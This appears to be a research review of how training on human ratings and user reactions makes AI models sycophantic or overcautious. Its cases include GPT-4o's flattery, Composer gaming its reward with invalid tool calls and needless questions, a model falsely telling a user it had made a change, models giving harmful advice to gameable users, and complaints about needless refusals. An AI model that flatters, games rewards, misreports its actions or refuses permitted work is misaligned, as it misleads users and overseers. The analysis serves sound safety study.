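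Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with a false belief. They have not tested their minimal correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. They worry most about the detector that decides whether a response agrees. People often imply their views without stating them, so any detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit those mistakes. It is probably even harder to tell which requests to an agent are mistaken, because that can depend on a log nobody has read.

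*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a related correction. Its reward model is a weighted sum of explicit criteria, fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed when guided by Claude's constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. When the researchers changed it to a penalty, the trained models' feedback depended less on users' stated opinions. They could make this change only because sycophancy was a separate criterion.

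### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or contests a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that sided with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with three public reward models. The agreeing responses received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections did on the rest.

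The gap in reward also predicted the effect of best-of-N sampling, which made answers more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory, though the theory is little help in estimating how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The reward models were small, and the two sets of responses may also have differed in tone because they came from different instructions.

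In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier suggestion that flaws in people's judgments might cause sycophancy. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about six percentage points.

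Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had chosen the most convincing sycophantic responses from thousands of samples. The results suggest that an agent is much more likely to earn a high reward for a warning that includes evidence than for a bare "this is unsafe".

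Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' general taste for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much responses in three human preference datasets validated the user. Raters preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two responses most often validated the user equally.

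These figures allow a rough check on the worked example. Excluding ties, the more validating response won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. With that gap, training at β = 1 would lower the agent's objection rates to 51% and 7%, compared with 36% and 4% when raters prefer compliance 73% of the time. Validating what someone says differs from carrying out an order, so the true figure for agents could be higher or lower.

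An average can also hide important cases. In all three datasets, raters favoured validation when the user's factual claim was valid, as they should. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favoured validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain much of this difference. Chatbot Arena voters pick their personal favourite, while Community Alignment asks people more explicitly about values.

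Attitudes to refusal also vary between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed preference data in which about 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were refusals. Because the two rates are about equal, refusals were chosen in about half of the pairs in which only one response refused. Training on this data would not push a model towards or away from refusing, whereas training on the Chatbot Arena votes in the previous section would push it strongly away.

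Bhattacharjee and colleagues also observed amplification during training, with an automated judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write two scoring guides for each, one that emphasised the value and one that suppressed it. The guide that emphasised social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each guide. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts, and after 1,000 steps 2.95 points more often. The gap grew steadily, as the theory predicts, but it remained small even though the researchers had chosen values likely to widen it.

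### Sycophancy that comes from elsewhere

The formulas describe how training changes a model's behaviour, but the 60% and 10% in the worked example come from earlier stages of training. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model in the ordinary sense. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, before training it on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different points in this process, measuring how far a user's claim shifted the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

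They found that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving way when the user contests an answer have different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. But base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident.

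The second behaviour is closer to the case where an engineer insists after a warning, and it was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give way less often and OLMo 2 give way more. Biased raters therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in these models. Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on models with seven or eight billion parameters and looked only at the letter of the answer, so they could not test whether a model that reasons before replying would hold out better.

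Their method also reveals a problem with counting changed answers. A model switches only when the user's claim shifts its probabilities by more than its original answer's lead. Later training made those leads much larger, so a model could switch less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight. In conversation, the larger leads often did little to prevent switching. When the user named a different answer in the second message, the later versions switched on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, and several switched almost as readily when they had been nearly certain.

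Preference training can also create sycophancy without anyone preferring it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. During DPO, the share of correct answers that the model dropped when a user contested them rose from 12% to 32%. Yet the data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for a reasonable update.

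The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The reward that best fits such labels is how much more likely the large model is to write a response than the small one. A policy that learns this difference also picks up habits of the large model that appear nowhere in the data, and this large model gave way 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. An agent could stop making justified objections in the same way, even if no rater had seen an objection.

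### Can preference data be repaired?

Quan Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the problem comes from the form of the data. Which of two responses is better depends on who is asking, what they know and many qualities that affect one another. A single choice between the responses loses most of this information but keeps any surface feature that tends to accompany the better one, such as agreement. Quan Cheng concludes that "no amount of preference data can eliminate this problem" and would rely instead on what people reject, because a factual error or a forbidden act can be checked on its own.

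The formulas support only part of this argument. Collecting more choices from the same biased raters would just measure their 73% preference for compliance more precisely. But comparing two responses doesn't force raters to prefer compliance. In the last row of the table, they make the same kind of comparison but favour the justified objection, so the agent's rate rises to 80%. Shapira and colleagues' penalty is a second kind of repair, which corrects the reward without changing the raters' choices. Quan Cheng cites their account of how sycophancy grows but does not discuss the correction.

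Learning from prohibitions has its own difficulties. A rule such as "Do not delete a table that a program still reads" is harder to check than it looks, because somebody has to read the logs, just as a good rater would. Prohibitions also only rule responses out, and a refusal breaks very few of them, so an agent trained on prohibitions alone could drift towards over-refusal. Quan Cheng accepts that helpfulness may need positive preferences. The paper is a position paper without experiments, and one piece of its evidence is doubtful. It cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. However, in Sharma and colleagues' tests, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

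In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each seems to turn out. They prove that if the user misperceives outcomes in a fixed way, their choices look exactly like those of an accurate user in a different environment, so no method that uses only the choices can tell the two users apart better than chance. Their model does not involve pairs of responses, but ratings raise a similar problem. If raters choose deletion over a warning 73% of the time, they may dislike warnings, or they may have seen mostly databases where warnings were pointless.

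Biechy and colleagues also show that intervening can help reveal a user's bias. If an observer makes one option fail repeatedly, an accurate user stops choosing it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. The same test can fail to reveal a fixed bias. The two-database experiment proposed in the previous section would use a similar intervention, because the researchers would know in advance which deletion breaks billing.

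A developer who has known answers of this kind can also rebalance the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recording whether each user's claim is valid, then reweighting the pairs so that training doesn't push the model to agree when it should correct the user. Deleting suspicious examples seems less promising. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that appeared most responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy, but the sycophancy barely changed because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset. Changing which models wrote the responses worked better. Training only on the half of the data in which a judge had picked the pairs from 23 different models produced less than half the increase in sycophancy.

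## What happened when developers acted on users' reactions?

OpenAI, Meta and the code editor company Cursor have each described what happened when they used customers' reactions to change a commercial model. OpenAI's and Meta's customers were chatting, while Cursor's were programmers directing a coding agent. Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which decide what to publish and rarely isolate the effect of a single change. An academic experiment with simulated users controlled what changed, but it used much smaller models.

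### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that one user jokingly proposed opening a café that serves soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea "has potential". In this report's terms, the model had stopped making justified objections.

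OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

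For example, suppose a frank answer earns 0.5 more reward than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.2 towards flattery (the numbers are invented). The frank answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training begins to make flattery more common. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no reversal.

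Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the responses of the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward. If those clicks favour flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

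OpenAI says some of its expert testers found that the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning, citing three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it.

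Complaints began immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The A/B test may have missed the problem because users clicked to rate one answer at a time, and a compliment that can be pleasant once soon looks ridiculous when the model repeats it for every idea.

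The previous version was also sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, so it was not a neutral baseline. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may not be enough, because HH also did well on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a click. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people likewise said they were more likely to return to the model that took their side.

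Pressure from users continued after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Hearts at Meta

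Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up clicks partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

Users give a heart to only about one response in 1,000. Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in the training data, but they still counted every response without a heart as a negative example. If a user read and followed a correct warning without giving it a heart, the warning would therefore have counted as a negative example.

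The reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

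| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means that hearts rose from about 100 to about 128 per 100,000 responses. The training that produced this gain changed the model's tone for all users. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

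With a weight of 0.1, safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points and false refusals fell by 1.1. A higher threshold for refusing would have the same effect. With a weight of 0.3, violations were still 1.3 points above their starting level, but false refusals returned almost to theirs. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates, so differences this small could be due to chance.

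The fall in helpfulness and the rise in farewells are clearer. People often give a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?". The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. A model should ask what an unclear message means, but asking keeps the conversation going, and the reward favoured ending it.

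These side effects appeared even though the reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in the rate of hearts. It was poor, however, at telling factual responses from false ones. Han and colleagues discovered the side effects by reading responses and counting words, while the rate of hearts kept improving. Their remedy was to try several weights and favour the lower one. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a farewell is rewarded only when the user wants to leave.

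### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor's agent, Composer, edits code and runs commands for programmers, which makes it the commercial case closest to the engineer with the `orders_old` table. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' responses. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current model and converts what users did into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from almost the same model that Cursor is training. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

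In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't separate these effects, and faster responses may have prevented some of the complaints.

Both user measures can also be misleading about objections. An angry reply to a justified warning could count as a dissatisfied follow-up. Deleting the live table without warning the user could count as a success, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, long before anyone notices the billing failure.

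Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in the reward during training. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Most genuine attempts at a hard task fail and earn bad rewards, so training makes them less likely. Broken tool calls were not in the training data, so they could become more likely as genuine attempts became less likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

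The other gap concerned clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. A risky edit with a 30% chance of being kept would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while asking a question would score 0, so Composer would get a higher reward by asking.

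Up to this point the incentive to ask is reasonable, since an agent that will probably get an edit wrong should often ask first. With a 90% chance of success, editing would earn 0.8 and asking would earn less. But Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, the incentive never shifted toward editing, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward. They do not say what the quirk was. A reward that scored only the edit made after the question would have this effect. If the user's answer raised the chance of success from 90% to 95%, asking first would earn 0.9 instead of 0.8, with nothing deducted for the minute the user spent answering.

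Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and adjusted the reward to stabilise that rate. Training on users' reactions had led Composer to raise too many objections, in the form of questions, which shows that such training does not always make a model more compliant.

The reward also favoured questions when an edit was likely to fail, whether or not the instruction was a mistake. Deleting the live table `orders_old` is technically easy, so an agent trained this way might do it at once and then ask three questions about a difficult but harmless rewrite. A stable rate of editing would not reveal this problem, because the agent could ask the right number of questions but mostly about the wrong tasks.

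Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a programmer types, offer a simpler version of the choice between acting and holding back. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accepted and rejected. According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Holding back was probably an improvement here, because unwanted suggestions interrupt the programmer.

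GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that heavy emphasis on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures as well, including how many of the accepted characters users kept. An agent rewarded for every approved step could similarly gain by splitting its work into trivial steps that nobody would reject.

### Complaints about refusals and GPT-5.3 Instant

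OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026), which announced a new default chat model, says users had found its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, overly cautious or preachy and had complained that it refused questions it could have answered safely. OpenAI promised significantly fewer unnecessary refusals and less moralising before an answer, but gave no refusal rate for either model.

Its example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to explain the physics but declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range. It then listed the kinds of help it considered safe and asked whether the user meant a game, a story, physics lessons or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant started on the calculation and asked for the information it needed, which was the draw weight, arrow mass and distance.

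On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. It reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed sexual content and self-harm. The scores are the share of responses that contained no content that OpenAI's policies forbid, in conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Two months later, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported new tests of both models, using the latest version of each.

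| Category | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant, tested in March | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant, tested in May |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6% → 86.6% | 94.0% → 85.7% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% → 89.5% | 93.6% → 88.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.5% → 92.6% | 95.9% → 92.5% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 83.2% → 92.1% | 94.7% → 92.7% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% → 78.1% | 76.6% → 86.7% |

The order of events is consistent with users' complaints leading OpenAI to reduce refusals, and with that reduction making the model less safe, but it does not prove either link. The release also changed how the model used web results, how it wrote and how accurate it was, and any of those changes could have altered its answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI does not say what it changed in training to reduce refusals. It could have used ratings, new example answers, revised rules or all three.

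The move towards fewer refusals had also started earlier. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, the model people later called preachy, already refused fewer requests for sexualised text than GPT-5.1 Instant. Yet it scored slightly higher for sexual content (92.7% compared with 91.7%). So a model can refuse less without scoring worse on this test, and the later drop may have had another cause.

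Some of the differences also reversed between March and May. The apparent decline on graphic violence became an improvement, and the large gain on non-violent wrongdoing became a small loss. OpenAI had already said the decline on graphic violence had low statistical significance. The declines on sexual content and self-harm appeared both times, so they are less likely to be noise, but repeating a test can't identify what caused them.

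In contrast to the test results, OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it reviewed conversations from its online experiments. The difference may be because the difficult cases in the test are rare in ordinary conversations, or because the test doesn't reflect how people ask for help. OpenAI said it would investigate. For sexual content, it relies partly on safeguards outside the model, which the tests in the May card leave out.

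In the card's medical results, GPT-5.3 Instant did 4.4% better at seeking context when important information was missing. But it did worse in emergencies, with a 10.1% drop related to when it should ask for more context before referring someone to care. A single measure of caution, such as how often the model asks questions, would not show that it improved in one situation and got worse in the other.

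The safety scores recovered in later releases. The next model, GPT-5.5 Instant, initially did even worse on sexual content, scoring 80.6% in the May tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports an August retest of the models that included two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. The June update scored 97.0% on sexual content and 93.7% on self-harm, compared with 88.8% and 84.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant. These tests penalise forbidden content but not over-refusal, so they cannot show whether the needless refusals came back too. To find out whether reducing refusals causes unsafe answers, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that change, then test both on harmless and harmful requests.

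### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, ran controlled comparisons of this kind, though with simulated users. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy users whose ratings came from another language model. Half of these users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded responses for serving a short-sighted wish, such as an excuse to drink. The other half's ratings more closely reflected how good the advice was. Safe responses could still earn high rewards from gameable users, for instance by being warm or personal.

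The experiment used three settings:

- In Therapy Talk, the model acted as a life coach for people with existing problems, such as substance abuse. Its instructions described the gameable users as insecure and easily persuaded.
- In Action Advice, a general chatbot heard from people who were considering something harmful for the first time. Only their writing style, which sought validation, distinguished the gameable users.
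- In Political Question-Answer, gameable users held entrenched political views and rewarded answers that agreed with them.

Eshuijs and colleagues used a separate model to score how harmful each response was, then compared the scores for gameable and other users. In one example from Action Advice, a trained model told a 23-year-old who was thinking of taking up smoking to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try". When a stressed new parent asked about smoking, the model suggested healthier ways to relax. A developer who tested the model only on users like the parent would have seen nothing wrong.

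In Therapy Talk, larger models exploited gameable users much less than small ones did, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

Safety training seems to explain the protection in Therapy Talk. Each model learned only from its own responses, five per prompt. If safety training has made harmful encouragement so rare that it never appears among those five, users cannot reward it, which fits the formula in the previous section. To test this explanation, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters without prior chat or safety training. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all.

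In Action Advice, the model had no instruction to act like a therapist and had to infer from the user's tone what would please them, which larger models appear to have been better at. When the researchers changed the prompt to describe the chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. When the researchers also stated which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern was close to the one in Therapy Talk.

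This does not quite show that safety training made anything worse. Only Therapy Talk included a comparison with untrained models. In the other settings, larger and more capable models did worse, but they had not necessarily received more safety training. The more cautious reading is that safety training protected users when the prompt made the danger obvious, and failed when the strongest cue was what the user wanted to hear.

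The failures were hard to predict. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated the two kinds of user the same at the start of training. The 4-billion-parameter model continued to do so for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the two smaller Qwen models. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become exploitative. A sycophancy test was predictive in Action Advice, where models that had scored as less sycophantic exploited users less.

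Eshuijs and colleagues also analysed which features of a response earned rewards from gameable users. Refusals and cautious phrases lowered the reward in all three settings, but questions raised it in the two advice settings. Many of these were open questions about the user's feelings, which invite more conversation without challenging the plan. The result suggests that an agent could keep some objections by phrasing them as questions, but users might give less reward to a question that raises a real objection, such as "Did you know that billing still reads this table?"

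The users were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often real people give ratings like these. A second language model agreed poorly with the one that supplied the rewards, so even the simulated satisfaction depends on which model simulates the user. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones.

### What the five cases share

| Case | Reaction that counted | What it left out | Effect on objections | What revealed the problem |
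|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Harm from agreeable advice | Fewer | Public complaints |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | The value of responses without a heart | Fewer questions, perhaps more unsafe answers | Reading and counting responses |
| Composer | Edits and other user responses | The user's time spent on questions | More questions | Monitoring of the edit rate |
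| GPT-5.3 Instant | Complaints about refusals | Refusals that users were right to receive | Fewer refusals | Safety tests, though the cause is unclear |
| Simulated users | Predicted satisfaction | Long-term harm | Less caution with gameable users | A separate judge of harm |

In each case, users' reactions reflected some drawbacks of a response but not others. Where training on those reactions clearly caused the change, the model moved towards behaviour whose drawbacks they didn't reflect. This explains why Composer began to ask too many questions while GPT-4o agreed too much. Their users need not have had opposite tastes, because Composer's training didn't penalise needless questions and GPT-4o's penalised unwarranted praise very little.

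To see the problem, the developers also needed a measurement independent of the reward. With more users, OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 would only have measured the same preference for flattery more precisely. The impressions of OpenAI's testers were vague and came from far fewer people, but they were more useful because they didn't depend on clicks.

Most of the remedies changed how much a model objected, agreed or asked. OpenAI restored an older version, Meta's researchers favoured a smaller weight and Cursor stabilised the rate of edits. These steps can reverse a shift in how readily a model does these things, but they don't make it better at judging when it should. Of the three, only Meta's researchers published both kinds of error, unsafe answers and false refusals, for the same versions of a model.

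Cursor's fix for broken tool calls went further because it corrected the label on each example. A program can check whether a tool call is valid. To label a clarifying question the same way, someone would have to determine whether the agent needed to ask it, and they couldn't tell that from whether the user kept an edit or replied with annoyance.

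## What does a reaction change when the model is not retrained?

Most reactions are never used in training, but they can still change what an agent does next. They stay in the conversation, saved notes, permission settings and sometimes records that other agents read. The evidence on conversations comes from chat users and simulated users, while the figures on permissions come from people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

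### When people contest Claude's advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude gives way in ordinary chats. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life, such as whether to take a job. An automated grader then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

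Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people contested what it said, and in 9% of the others. People contested Claude most often on relationships, in 21% of conversations about them, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. But only 12% of all the conversations were about relationships, so most of the contested ones were about other topics.

Insistence probably caused only part of the difference between 18% and 9%. The grader checked whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that check only if somebody challenges it. People may also be more likely to contest advice on subjects where Claude is sycophantic anyway. In relationship advice, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations but people contested only 21%, so some of the sycophancy must have occurred in conversations that nobody contested. Anthropic suggests that hearing only one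 side of a story also makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. It identified the kinds of pressure from users that tended to lead to sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic therefore used users' reactions to find the model's weaknesses, but not to decide which response to reward.

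Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by people through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of a conversation, with Claude's replies presented as its own, and had to continue it. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the rate also fell across the other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth after the user contested its answer. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

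Anthropic warns that many things change between generations of a model. It has no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new scenarios, so it cannot say how much they contributed. The test also measured only sycophancy, so a model that had simply become stubborn would have done well on it.

### New evidence or only pressure?

An engineer who disputes the warning about `orders_old` might reply, "I moved billing to a new table this morning." That is new evidence, and the agent should change its assessment. If the engineer replies, "I've been doing this for twenty years", the agent has learned nothing about the table. It may still have to delete the table, because the decision is the engineer's, but it shouldn't start saying that the table is unused.

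In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a correct user from a mistaken one. They asked seven models exam-style questions several times and kept only those that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a different answer, using the same kinds of message whether the model had been right or wrong. The user sometimes just disagreed and sometimes claimed expertise, repeated the answer or named a textbook, but never explained the reasoning behind the answer.

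Two rates summarise each model's behaviour: H, how often it gives way when the user is right, and F, how often it gives way when the user is wrong. Basta and colleagues combined them with formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ measures discrimination, and c is higher when the model gives way less readily to all users. As an invented example, suppose one model gives way to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong, while another gives way to 97% and 60%. Their d′ values are similar, at 1.68 and 1.63, but c is 0 for the first and −1.07 for the second. The second model abandons three times as many correct answers, mainly because it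 gives way more readily to everyone.

The two GPT-6 models were best at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B gave way 96–100% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, although it changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check. The other four models had d′ values below 0.9.

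More forceful wording made little difference, except that it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. In nearly every comparison, models were most likely to give way at the first challenge. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that additional rounds of feedback and revision increase sycophancy, lowering accuracy under false pressure by 6.3 percentage points on average. Both findings can be true if some models give way in later rounds, but fewer than in the first.

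Naming a textbook had a larger effect. It made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling when the user was right, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A citation looks like evidence, but the models could not look up the textbooks to check them.

Basta and colleagues also tested the models as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without verification. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer in the first test. This is probably because the support agent had a clear rule and a system message that established whether the rule allowed the change. In the database example, the logs could serve the same purpose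 as that message, provided the agent reads them.

The smallest model, Ministral 3B, did break the rule, mostly when the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely made an unverified change, but it refused half of the verified requests, and in a fifth of them it falsely told the user it had made a change. A user who heard that would have no reason to insist.

### Damaging work that was already correct

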